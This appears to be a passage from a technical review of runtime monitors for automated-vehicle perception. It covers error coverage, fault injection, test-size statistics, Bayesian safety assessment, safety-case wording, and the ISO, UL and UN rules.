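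Using a learned output in the geometric check can reintroduce a shared cause of failure, and Bansal and colleagues prove when it does. They model the software as a graph in which a fault can pass along each connection. If the check uses an output that also feeds the detector, one fault can reach both, and the probability that they fail together rises above zero. They therefore allow the check to use only outputs that neither feed the detector nor depend on it.

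They count lane detection as independent in this sense. But in their test car, one network produces both the lanes and the obstacles from the same sensor data, so a single bad input could corrupt both. The guarantee assumes that the lanes are correct, which is harder to defend with this design.

A check can also avoid unnecessary stops by sending the obstacle's position to the planner before braking. In a separate simulation with an obstacle in the car's own lane, the car finished 29 of 39 runs with this kind of check.

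*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that limits false alarms by watching only the corridor that the vehicle's body will sweep through. The monitor has its own lidar low on the front of the vehicle, its own small computer and control of the brakes, but it takes the planned path from the main system. In simulated trials on curves with an obstacle on the outer edge of the path, watching a simpler parallelogram led to a collision in 36 percent of trials because the obstacle entered it too late. Watching the full corridor prevented every collision.

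The team tested the braking decision separately, with simulated object positions at speeds of up to 30 km/h. For a braking vehicle ahead, the monitor missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. For a pedestrian-sized object crossing the path, it missed 24 percent of 34,663 avoidable collisions, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 percent. The simulation used no lidar points, so these misses come from the decision rule and noise in the positions. Losing lidar returns in fog would cause more misses.

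Pan and colleagues accept the 24 percent because they expect the main system to react first to a crossing object that stays visible for several scans. But in a persistent miss, the main system never reacts, so the 24 percent applies in full.

### Reports from other vehicles and roadside sensors

A vehicle ahead or a sensor on a pole may clearly see something that is hidden from the car, far from it or obscured by glare. Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues, in *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, propose using standard radio messages to compare these views. Vehicles and roadside units broadcast the objects they detect, and pedestrians and cyclists can send their positions from a phone. A monitor merges the reports into one model of the scene and checks each vehicle's detections against it. If the model contains a pedestrian that the car does not report, the monitor can hand control to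 a backup.

The proposal includes a plan for a simulation but no measurements. The monitor works only where other participants cover the same stretch of road, so it would not help a lone car at night. It also depends on accurate positions, since an error of one lane width would make a parked trailer appear to be in the car's path. A report of a trailer that has stood there for minutes could arrive long before the car does, but a report of a pedestrian stepping off the curb would have to arrive within a fraction of a second.

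Castelino and colleagues also describe a trade-off in where to run the monitor. A monitor on a roadside computer cannot slow down the car's own software, but it receives only the data in the messages and may react too late. A monitor on board has access to more data, but it competes with the driving software for computing power.

Other vehicles provide independent evidence only if their detectors and viewing conditions differ from the car's. Five robotaxis from one company run the same detector, so all five may miss the overturned truck, and in a majority vote they would then overrule a roadside sensor that detects it. All the participants may also be in the same fog. A phone that sends its owner's position avoids both problems, but an overturned truck may not be sending its position.

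### Which checks can reveal which errors

The table includes the checks on movement and object parts described earlier. Each entry states what the check can reveal in principle. Tests are needed to measure how often it does so.

| Check | Persistent miss | Stable misclassification | Common-cause error | Physical adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal check | No | No | Only if the shared error changes over time | Only if the effect comes and goes |
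| Cross-sensor check | If the other channel detects the object | If the other channel reports another class | No, if both outputs agree | If it fools only one channel |
| Class against movement | No | If the two classes move differently | Wrong classes only, if the movement does not fit | If it changes the class, but not if it hides the object |
| Object against its parts | If the check finds the parts | If the parts belong to another class | If the check's networks escape the cause | If it does not fool these networks too |
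| Signals inside the detector | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly, and not if the sensor records no trace | Untested |
| Unusual inputs | If the object makes the input unusual | Seldom, since many such objects look ordinary | Sometimes, for fog or rare objects | Untested |
| Embeddings and reference images | If a reference resembles the scene | If a reference separates the classes | If the second model escapes the cause | Untested |
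| Lidar geometry | Yes, within the stated range, height and weather | No | Yes for shared training data or labels, no for fog | Yes, if a printed patch hides an object from a camera |
| Other vehicles and roadside sensors | If one of them detects the object | If one of them reports another class | Not if they share the software or the weather | If it works only from the car's viewpoint |

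## Estimating how many errors the monitor leaves undetected

A test of a monitor often ends in a single coverage figure, such as 99 percent. A safety argument needs the number of errors that occur without an alarm, and this depends on the mix of errors as well as on the monitor. For each kind of error, an engineer needs the rate λ at which perception makes it and the monitor's coverage c of that kind. The rate of undetected errors is then

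U = λ₁(1 − c₁) + λ₂(1 − c₂) + …

with one term for each kind.

Suppose that in a million encounters a perception system makes 1,000 transient errors, which last a frame or two, and 100 persistent ones, which last the whole encounter. A flicker check catches 99 percent of the transient errors and none of the persistent ones.

| Kind of error | Errors per million encounters | Coverage | Undetected |
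|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 1,000 | 99% | 10 |
| Persistent | 100 | 0% | 100 |
| Both | 1,100 | 90% | 110 |

A team that had tested the monitor only on transient errors would apply the 99 percent coverage to all 1,100 errors and expect 11 undetected ones, a tenth of the true number. Counting transient and persistent errors separately also helps the team decide what to work on. Raising the coverage of transient errors to 99.9 percent would catch 9 more errors, while a new check that detects only one in ten persistent errors would catch 10 more.

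The pooled figure of 90 percent holds only for this mix of errors. The braking monitor of Pan and colleagues missed 24 percent of the avoidable collisions with crossing objects but almost none of those with a braking vehicle ahead. Its pooled coverage is 95.2 percent because the simulations contained four times as many collisions with vehicles ahead. If both types were equally common, its coverage would be 88 percent. These figures leave out collisions that even an ideal braking system could no longer have avoided. To count every undetected error, an engineer has to include those collisions with a coverage of zero.

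Only some undetected errors cause a collision. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car that seldom detected the vehicle ahead could still avoid hitting it if the gaps between detections were short enough. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3 percent of the highway runs ended in a collision, after the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as new. To estimate the number of collisions, engineers can multiply each term of the sum by the share of those errors that cause one. If that share is 1 percent for transient errors and 50 percent for persistent ones, the 110 undetected errors cause about 50 collisions, of which transient errors cause 0.1.

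The sum leaves out any kind of error that nobody listed, however often it occurs. To check the result, engineers can label a random sample of encounters in which the monitor raised no alarm, and count the errors. In this example, a sample of 30,000 would contain about three undetected errors. The predicted rate of 11 per million would imply an average of 0.3 errors in a sample that size, so finding three would be good evidence against the prediction.

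### Coverage measured by injecting faults

Persistent errors are too rare for a team to wait for them, so engineers often create errors on purpose, which is called fault injection. They alter the sensor data, the network or its output, and count how often the monitor raises an alarm. The result is the monitor's coverage of the injected faults, which matches its coverage on the road only if real errors resemble the injected ones.

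Whether an injected error is intermittent or permanent can completely change the result of a simulation. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. In about half of them, it altered the list of objects that the car's control software receives, introducing an error such as a missed vehicle, a phantom vehicle or a delay. An intermittent error is redrawn at random in every control cycle, which lasts 14.5 milliseconds on average. A permanent error is drawn once at the start of the run and stays until the end.

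Suppose an engineer uses this method to test a flicker check and sets the probability of a missed vehicle to 5 percent. With intermittent errors, the vehicle drops out at least once within the first second in about 97 percent of runs, and the check fires. With permanent errors, the vehicle is missing throughout one run in twenty, and the check never fires. The measured coverage is therefore near 100 percent for intermittent errors and zero for permanent errors, even though both tests use the same 5 percent setting.

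Nascimento and colleagues measured collisions, not monitor coverage. Five of their six error types significantly raised the odds of a collision. The sixth, a proportional error in the measured distance, brought the cars closer together without significantly increasing collisions. The severity factor in the sum should therefore also differ between error types.

Injecting errors can estimate a monitor's coverage c, but the error rate λ still has to come from recordings of normal driving, scored by encounter. If analysis on paper has already shown that a check cannot react to a kind of error, injecting that error only confirms that the check's coverage of it is zero.

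Coverage is also hard to measure during real driving, because when an alarm makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened without it. A safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how analysts reconstruct the missing outcome by simulating the drive from the data logged before the alarm. The result depends on the simulation, especially how it models other drivers' reactions.

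In one invented example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. It is right 99.992 percent of the time, but that figure is almost useless for estimating its coverage, which depends on how many dangerous situations occurred. If there were four, the monitor caught half of them, and if there were 200, it caught 99 percent.

### How many encounters a test needs

If perception makes persistent errors at a rate p per encounter, the probability that N independent encounters contain none is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e⁻ᵖᴺ. This probability falls to 5 percent when pN reaches ln 20, or about 3. A test of N encounters with no persistent errors therefore puts an upper limit of 3/N on p at 95 percent confidence. With one error the limit rises to 4.7/N, and with two to 6.3/N.

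In the example above, persistent errors occur in one encounter in 10,000. A test of 10,000 encounters has a 37 percent chance of containing none, and the team might then conclude that these errors do not happen. The result would support only a claim that the rate is below 300 per million encounters. To support a claim of at most 100 per million, the team would need 30,000 encounters without a persistent error.

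The same rule applies to coverage. If a monitor catches all of 300 different injected faults of one kind, its coverage of that kind is at least 99 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A system whose error rate is exactly at the claimed limit passes such a test only 5 percent of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a true error rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

N is the number of independent trials, and many frames of one object amount to roughly one trial. For errors that last a whole encounter, a test with 1,000 encounters of 14 frames each supports only a rate below 0.3 percent. A team that counted all 14,000 frames as trials would claim a rate below 0.02 percent. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a tracker that reported a nonexistent object about 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. This was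 one error, although it filled 39 frames.

The cause of an error determines whether successive frames add information. According to *The missing link* (2021), a proposal for safety cases for perception, rain may disturb the measured position of an oncoming car independently in each frame, whereas a disturbance caused by the car's reflective paint recurs in every frame. Repeated approaches to the same trailer also add little information, as with patches.

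Under the 3/N rule, showing that a whole driving system has fewer than 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, the limit civil aviation uses for catastrophic failures, would take 3 × 10⁹ hours of driving without a fatal accident. Berk and colleagues used the same limit as an example and calculated about 2 × 10⁹ hours, using a Bayesian method that starts from a prior distribution for the accident rate. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need about 23 years to complete those 2 × 10⁹ hours.

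Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many camera frames people would have to label to prove that perception is safer than a human driver. Their most favorable case has these steps:

1. On German roads in 2019, drivers covered about 250 million km for each fatality.
2. One labeled frame every 10 m makes 25 billion frames.
3. The factor of 3 for 95 percent confidence raises this to 75 billion.
4. If people expect an automated car to be ten times safer than a human driver, the number becomes 750 billion.
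5. If perception may cause at most half of the remaining fatal accidents, it becomes 1.5 trillion.

Labeling these frames would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year. Less favorable assumptions raise the estimate to 23,000 trillion frames. The factors in steps 4 and 5 and the 10 m spacing are assumptions. Wider spacing would reduce the labeling but not the 15 billion km of driving.

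### Testing two channels separately

Redundant channels might reduce the number of test encounters needed. Suppose a car has a camera channel and a lidar channel, and they must not both miss the same object in more than one encounter in a million. If the channels err independently, each can miss up to one object in a thousand. To show this with 95 percent confidence, each channel has to pass about 3,000 encounters without a miss, or about 3,700 if the confidence applies to both limits together.

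These tests provide very little evidence about the joint miss rate unless the two channels' misses are independent. If the misses have a correlation of only 0.01, the joint miss rate is 11 per million, eleven times the limit. To support a joint rate of 1 per million directly, the team needs about 3 million encounters in which both channels ran and never missed the same object.

Proving independence first does not reduce the driving required. For the joint rate to stay at 10⁻⁶, the lidar may miss at most one in a thousand of the objects that the camera misses. Showing this takes a sample of 3,000 objects that the camera missed and the lidar detected, with no lidar misses. The camera misses one object in a thousand, so collecting this sample takes 3 million encounters.

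Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels would cut the 1.5 trillion frames in their example to 52 million. With a correlation of 0.01, the number is still 37 billion. Berk and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate that a vote among three sensors would require 1,000 hours of testing per sensor.

### From detection probabilities to a safe stop

A missed frame matters only if it prevents the car from stopping in time, so an alternative is to measure the detector and calculate the rest. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. They aim for a lower bound on the probability that the car stops in time, and build it in four steps:

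1. They divide the distance to the obstacle into ranges, for example 5 m wide, and count how often the detector finds the obstacle in each.
2. They replace each of these shares with a confidence interval. For all intervals to be right together with 95 percent confidence, each one has to be stricter. With 40 ranges, each needs a confidence of about 99.9 percent.
3. They widen each interval, because the detection probability also changes within a range. A curve fitted to all the data gives an estimate of this change.
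4. They combine the intervals with a model of the car. In each time step, the distance shrinks according to the speed, and the speed drops if the car brakes. The car brakes only in steps in which the detector reports the obstacle. A program called a model checker then finds the lowest and the highest probability of a safe stop that any values within the intervals allow.

The team tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with the detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure the detector, they drove toward the Prius 500 times at 6 m/s, which gave 181,000 images. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s and had to brake by itself. It crashed in 330 of them, so the true crash probability lies between 62 and 70 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

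The calculated range contained the measured result for every distance-range width the team tried. An earlier method without confidence intervals never did. Without step 3, the calculation was right only for narrow distance ranges.

The proof assumes that each detection is a fresh random draw whose probability depends only on the car's current state, such as its distance. Misses in successive steps would then be independent given the state, but persistent misses are not. The earlier detector that always misses one object in a thousand finds 94.9 percent of appearances, so an interval from 94 to 96 percent correctly bounds its detection rate. With that interval, the calculated probability of missing the stopped trailer 14 times in a row is at most 0.06¹⁴, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁸. The true probability is 0.001, so the calculated lower bound on safety is too high.

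The case study could not have revealed this problem because every run used the same Prius, so no differences between objects could make the detector miss some of them every time. Two-thirds of the runs also ended in a crash, and agreement at such a high crash rate is weak evidence about a system that should crash once in a million encounters. The confidence intervals also treat the 181,000 images as independent, although each approach supplied about 360 similar ones.

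An engineer can partly fix this by giving each type of object its own intervals, perhaps close to zero for an overturned truck, and weighting the results by how often each type occurs. To allow for the persistent misses that remain, they can multiply the calculated lower bound by 1 − q, where q is again the share of objects that the detector always misses. The test-size rule gives an upper limit on q, which is 0.0001 after 30,000 encounters without a persistent miss.

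### Counting evidence from before the test

A development team usually has some evidence about safety before a road test, such as simulation results or line-by-line verification of a simple backup system. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which specifies how probable every possible failure rate was before the test. If the test contains no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the chosen prior.

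Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε. Of all the prior distributions that fit this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After a test without failures, the worst case puts the probability θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the claimed limit p. The confidence in the limit after n failure-free miles is then

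θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues set the limit p to the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, and set the goal ε a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90 percent confident beforehand that the system meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a fatality to be 95 percent confident that it meets the limit. An assessor who is 10 percent confident beforehand needs 476 million. A well-known RAND Corporation study, which used no prior evidence, gave a figure of 275 million miles, the same as the 3/N rule.

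The formula also works for encounters. Suppose the claim is at most 100 persistent misses per million encounters, and the goal was 10 per million. The 3/N rule requires 30,000 encounters without a persistent miss. Under the formula, an assessor needs 8,300 if they start out 90 percent confident that the goal was met, 32,700 if 50 percent confident, and 57,000 if 10 percent confident. Prior evidence therefore shortens this test only if it makes it more likely than not that the goal was met.

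With this method, no amount of failure-free driving supports a claim stricter than the goal. A new software version also weakens the earlier evidence. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 percent sure, the new version needs 170 million, more than the old one did, because the strong confidence in the goal applied only to the old version.

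Even this cautious method can give too optimistic a result if the assessor records too little about a failure. In one scenario that Salako and Muhammad calculate, a monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a wrong one. An assessor who knows only that the decision was wrong needs about 10 billion further correct decisions to regain 95 percent confidence. An assessor who also knows whether it was a miss or a false alarm, and uses this in the calculation, needs a thousand times as many. Under weaker initial assumptions, no number of further correct decisions is enough to regain that confidence.

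Zhao and colleagues also assume that each mile is independent of the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop this assumption and find that failure-free tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if it was too low at the start. A system whose failures come in clusters, with long quiet periods between them, would also produce long runs without failures. For example, a car might miss nothing during a dry summer and then miss every parked vehicle on the first foggy morning.

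The confidence θ must therefore be based on evidence about the same kind of error that the claim covers. Even if the monitor caught a thousand simulated flickers, that would not justify 90 percent confidence that persistent misses are rare. Staged encounters with overturned trucks, crossing trailers and people in long coats could justify some confidence, but only for those kinds of objects.

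## Writing and judging a safety claim that rests on the monitor

A team that has estimated its undetected errors must then use the estimate to support a claim that a regulator or insurer can check. It makes this claim in a safety case, which the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to bring to market. The University of York (2022) publishes guidance on building safety cases for autonomous systems.

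### Where the monitor enters a safety case

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car does not hit stopped vehicles". The writer splits this claim into narrower ones and explains why together they are enough to support it. Evidence, such as test results and analyses, supports the narrowest claims. Assumptions are conditions the writer takes for granted, such as the car being able to brake at 6 m/s². If an assumption is false, the claim loses its support even when every test result is correct.

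For the stopped trailer, the argument could be that either the detector reports the trailer in time, or the monitor raises an alarm in time and the car brakes. The claim fails only in an encounter where neither happens. The evidence for the monitor therefore has to come from encounters in which the detector failed, because the others show only the monitor's false-alarm rate.

A designer also has to translate the safety objective into a condition that the monitor can check. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the distance to any obstacle, which a laser measures directly. On a road, a laser alone cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that stopped for everything the laser sensed would stop far too often. Camera images can be used to tell them apart, but only with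 a learned model. A car's monitor therefore usually checks less than the objective requires, and the designer has to state in the safety argument how much of the objective is left unchecked.

### Three wordings and the evidence each needs

| Wording | Evidence it needs | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| "The monitor detects perception failures" | Full coverage of every kind of failure | One failure without an alarm |
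| "The monitor detects inconsistent outputs" | The condition as a formula, hand-made traces, measured delays and false-alarm rate | One inconsistency of the stated type without an alarm |
| "Undetected errors in this operating domain are rarer than X per encounter" | Definitions of error and domain, and enough labeled, independent encounters to support X | More undetected errors in a new sample than X can explain |

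No test program can justify the first wording for a monitor that only checks consistency, because the trailer that the detector misses in all 14 frames is already a counterexample.

A team can establish the second wording within days, and it is true of a working flicker check. But it does not connect inconsistency with danger, so it cannot support a claim about collisions without evidence of how many dangerous errors are inconsistent. A hurried reader may also mistake it for the first. Adding the sentence "It raises no alarm if the detector misses an object in every frame" prevents this.

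A safety case can use only the third wording directly, and that wording takes the most work to support. The operating domain is the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the manufacturer designed the system. X has no meaning without that limit, because the rate in fog may be hundreds of times the rate in clear weather. The team also has to state how long an error must last to count and how confident it is in X.

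### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken wire, a flipped memory bit or a programming mistake. It defines diagnostic coverage as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. At the strictest of its four levels, the target allows at most 1 percent of the hardware's failure rate to come from faults that can cause a hazard directly because no mechanism catches them. The standard also sets targets for latent faults, which no mechanism detects and the driver doesn't notice, such as a monitor that has stopped working.

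ISO 26262 addresses silent errors only when they come from a malfunction. A network that misses an overturned truck because it has never seen one has not malfunctioned. A monitor may therefore reach 99 percent diagnostic coverage of memory faults and have no coverage of persistent misses. An assessor who finds a coverage figure in a safety case should check whether the team measured coverage of memory faults or of persistent misses.

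The standard also requires an analysis of dependent failures wherever a design relies on two elements being independent. The analysis covers common causes, such as a shared power supply, and cascades, in which one element's failure makes another fail. Teams can use it for learned channels too if they include training data, labels and specification among the things the channels share.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the relevant standard for errors that occur without a malfunction. BSI, the British standards body, also distinguishes the performance limitations covered by ISO 21448 from the system failures covered by ISO 26262. ISO 21448 concerns hazards from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance. The 2016 Williston crash is an example of insufficient specification, since Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing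 trucks. Performance is insufficient when, for example, a detector that should find stopped trailers misses some.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are meant to shrink the two hazardous areas. A runtime monitor can help with the unknown one, because each alarm may show engineers a scenario they had not thought of. An error that raises no alarm stays unknown, so a falling number of alarms is not evidence that few unknown hazards remain.

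ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in production vehicles. It covers, among other topics, "output insufficiencies", which are wrong or inadequate outputs from an AI element. These include persistent misses and stable misclassifications, whether or not a monitor raises an alarm. According to ISO, the document describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a claim that no unreasonable risk remains.

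UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case on a long list of topics, an assessment by people independent of the developers, and safety performance indicators, but it does not prescribe a design or a pass mark. Each indicator ties a measurement to a claim and sets a threshold beyond which the claim no longer holds. The indicators make UL 4600 useful against silent errors because developers have to decide in advance which observation would prove them wrong.

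### The state of the UN rules

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries such as the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country still has to bring such a text into its own law or give notice that it cannot.

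UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before sale, cannot enter into force before late January 2027. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30, it counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had given an earlier expected date for the new rules, about a month after the vote.

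Both texts require a manufacturer to run a safety management system, to test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and to submit a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle-regulation website, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely on these more than on pass/fail criteria. The system has to match a competent and careful human driver, which includes detecting relevant objects. An undetected trailer therefore counts against the system whether or not an alarm sounded, but the safety case has to show how often this happens.

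The texts also require "in-service monitoring", which is easy to confuse with runtime monitoring. It means that the manufacturer collects data from vehicles in use and reports incidents to the authorities. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British engineering consultancy, says its purpose is to validate the assumptions of the safety case and find where the manufacturer has to act. In-service monitoring can uncover errors that the runtime monitor missed, as long as the data do not come only from the runtime monitor's alarms.

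Much of the interpretation is still unsettled. In November 2026 the drafting bodies submitted a guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed discussing separate provisions for driving systems that consist of a single network, because their decisions are hard to trace after an accident.

For now, the rules differ by jurisdiction. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks. China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on topics for new voluntary guidance, including the safety case.

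### Whether a monitor with known gaps deserves credit

Many engineers hold that a monitor lowers risk even if it misses whole categories of error, and that a safety case should credit it for what it catches. Ferreira and colleagues support monitors because nobody can fully specify a learned model or test it under all conditions, so faults will remain after development. Their support is conditional. Because a monitor's effectiveness may vary between threats, they hold that its developers should test it against each threat the safety analysis identifies and score it by the wrong predictions it catches.

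Weast goes further and calculates the credit for redundancy. Weast estimates that a human driver causes an injury about once in 50,000 hours. If every dangerous sensing failure injured someone, either of Weast's two subsystems alone would be five times worse than the human, and the two together would be 2,000 times better if their failures were independent. (Weast writes 10,000 times, which does not follow from Weast's numbers.) With a correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems' failures, the car would be only 20 times better than the human, and with a correlation of 0.6 it would be about three times worse. The whole safety advantage depends on how independent the failures are, and Weast offers no measurement of that.

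Weast also argues that a sensing failure matters only if it stops the car from keeping a safe distance, so an object missed in one frame out of 60 may not count. This makes persistent misses more important, since they last long enough to affect that distance.

Opponents of such credit worry that it leads people to assume a system is safe. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with 27 programs, argued in 2011 that people who write safety cases tend to look for evidence that a system is safe, when they should look for evidence that it is not. The best-known example comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died. He found that the people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. People could easily make the same assumption about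 a system whose monitor has raised no alarm for a year.

Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, made a related point to NHTSA about the UN text. It warned that without independent evaluation, the manufacturer alone would decide whether its vehicle is safe enough, and the safety case could become a documentation exercise.

Drivers can also draw false confidence from a lack of alerts. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes under investigation may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to intervene. NHTSA inferred this from the circumstances of the crashes and has not measured how drivers behave when no alert comes. Neither Leveson nor Haddon-Cave studied teams that credit runtime monitors, so the evidence for this view is indirect. The opposing evidence comes mostly from tests that measure alarms, not from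 comparisons of fleets with and without a monitor.

The two views conflict less when the monitor's credit is given as a number for each kind of error. In the earlier example with transient and persistent errors, the car would have 60 collisions per million encounters without a monitor. The flicker check prevents about 10 of them, a real benefit but much smaller than its 90 percent coverage suggests. If the company then cites the monitor as a reason to let the car drive faster, and the share of the 100 persistent errors that end in a collision rises from 50 to 60 percent, the total returns to 60 collisions, which cancels the benefit.

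A safety claim can therefore credit the monitor for the kinds of error it has caught in tests, but that credit should not be used to justify higher speed, operation in worse weather or less testing where other kinds of error decide the outcome. The claim should give no credit for the absence of alarms when the monitor cannot detect the error.

### A claim about the stopped trailer

Suppose the car in the trailer example has two checks, the flicker assertion and a lidar check that always detects an obstacle from 75 m. The test results below are invented.

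The team's first version of the claim, "The monitor detects perception failures," is false because the flicker assertion misses the failure in the trace with 14 empty frames, and the lidar check can miss failures in fog.

The second draft is, "The monitor raises an alarm when a track appears, disappears and reappears within a second, or when the lidar finds an obstacle in the car's path that the detector does not report." This describes the design correctly, but a reader cannot tell from it how often the car will fail to stop.

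In the third draft, the team limits failures to 1 in 10,000 encounters with a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 25 m/s. An encounter is a failure if perception does not report the vehicle in time to stop and the monitor does not raise an alarm in time. The team then collects 30,000 labeled encounters, and the detector misses the vehicle for the whole reaction period in three of them. The flicker assertion fires in none of the three, so the team gives it no credit here. The lidar check raises an alarm in time in two, and the remaining miss goes undetected.

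With one undetected error, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 4.7 ÷ 30,000, or 1.6 in 10,000, so the results do not support the draft claim. The team could plan a new test of 47,000 encounters that allows at most one undetected error, or it could change the number in the claim. If it fixes the cause of the miss, the old test is weaker evidence for the new software version.

The team changes the number and adds the conditions of the test:

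*Software version 4.2 drives on dry divided highways with at least 100 m of visibility, at up to 25 m/s. When an upright vehicle stands in its lane, perception reports the vehicle or the monitor raises an alarm, early enough for the car to stop, in all but 1.6 of every 10,000 encounters (upper limit, 95 percent confidence). The claim does not cover vehicles lying on their side.*

| Assumption | Evidence | What would refute it |
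|---|---|---|
| The car stops within 65 m | Braking tests with the heaviest load and worn tires | A longer measured stop |
| The car leaves automated mode when visibility drops below 100 m | Approaches in fog of known density | A drive at 25 m/s in thicker fog |
| The labels include every stopped vehicle | A second labeling pass with another sensor | An unlabeled vehicle that the detector also missed |
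| The encounters are independent | Different vehicles, places and days | Several misses of one vehicle type or at one place |
| The test contains the same mix of vehicles as the road | Traffic counts and breakdown records | A vehicle type that is common on the road and rare in the test |
| The software on the road is version 4.2 | Update records | Any change to the detector, tracker or monitor |

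The word "dry" matters because the lidar check could have no time to raise an alarm on a wet road. If the car brakes at only 5 m/s² there, it needs 75 m to stop from 25 m/s. It would have to slow to 23 m/s to bring its stopping distance back within 65 m.

A vehicle can still encounter overturned trucks on the highway even if the claim excludes them, so the safety case needs a separate claim about them, which staged encounters could support.

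The team also has to show that 1.6 in 10,000 is low enough. If the car comes upon a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 1,000 km, the claim permits one undetected miss in about 6.3 million km. Matching the 2019 German rate of one death per 250 million km would require fewer than one in 40 of these misses to be fatal, even if nothing else caused a death. Consumer Reports asks NHTSA to clarify how it would measure equivalence to a "competent and careful human driver", and the acceptable value of X depends on the answer.

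### Questions for the assessor

Each question assumes a satisfactory answer to the one before it, so an assessor can stop at the first that the manufacturer cannot answer.

1. What counts as an error, how long must it last, and does the case count encounters or frames?
2. What does the monitor read, in which error-free scene would it read the same values, and how common is that scene?
3. For each of the four kinds of error, how often does perception make it and how often does the monitor catch it? A pooled coverage figure is not an answer.
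4. Did the errors in the coverage test arise during driving, or did engineers inject them? If they injected them, did the errors last as long as real ones?
5. What do the monitor and the detector share, and how many encounters did both miss?
6. What happens after an alarm, and how long does it take? The assessor should also ask whether anyone has delayed, muted or filtered alarms because there were too many, as Uber did with braking before the Tempe crash.
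7. How many independent encounters support the number, and who or what labeled them?
8. Who tried to refute the claim, how much did they know about the design, and do they work for the manufacturer?
9. Which observation on the road would make the manufacturer withdraw the claim, and does it collect the data that would reveal it?

### Signals that should reopen the claim

| Signal | What it puts in doubt |
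|---|---|
| A crash with no alarm before it | The rate of undetected errors |
| A driver or remote operator takes over for a hazard that the system never reported | The same rate, with many more cases than crashes provide |
| A track starts inside the stopping distance, and nothing could have hidden the object | The detection range or the visibility limit |
| The lidar check finds objects that the detector never reports, more often than in the test | The rate of persistent misses, although the monitor worked |
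| The number of alarms falls after a software update | Whether errors became rarer or only steadier |
| The car meets a new type of vehicle or road works | The match between test and road |

To find crashes without an alarm, investigators need the alarm log as well as the crash report. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for the number and type of visibility alerts during each drive that ended in a crash, and for the time between the last alert and the impact. NHTSA lists alerts not shown to the driver as a separate type. If such an alert preceded a crash, the monitor detected the problem but the warning never reached the driver, which requires a different repair than if the monitor had missed the problem.

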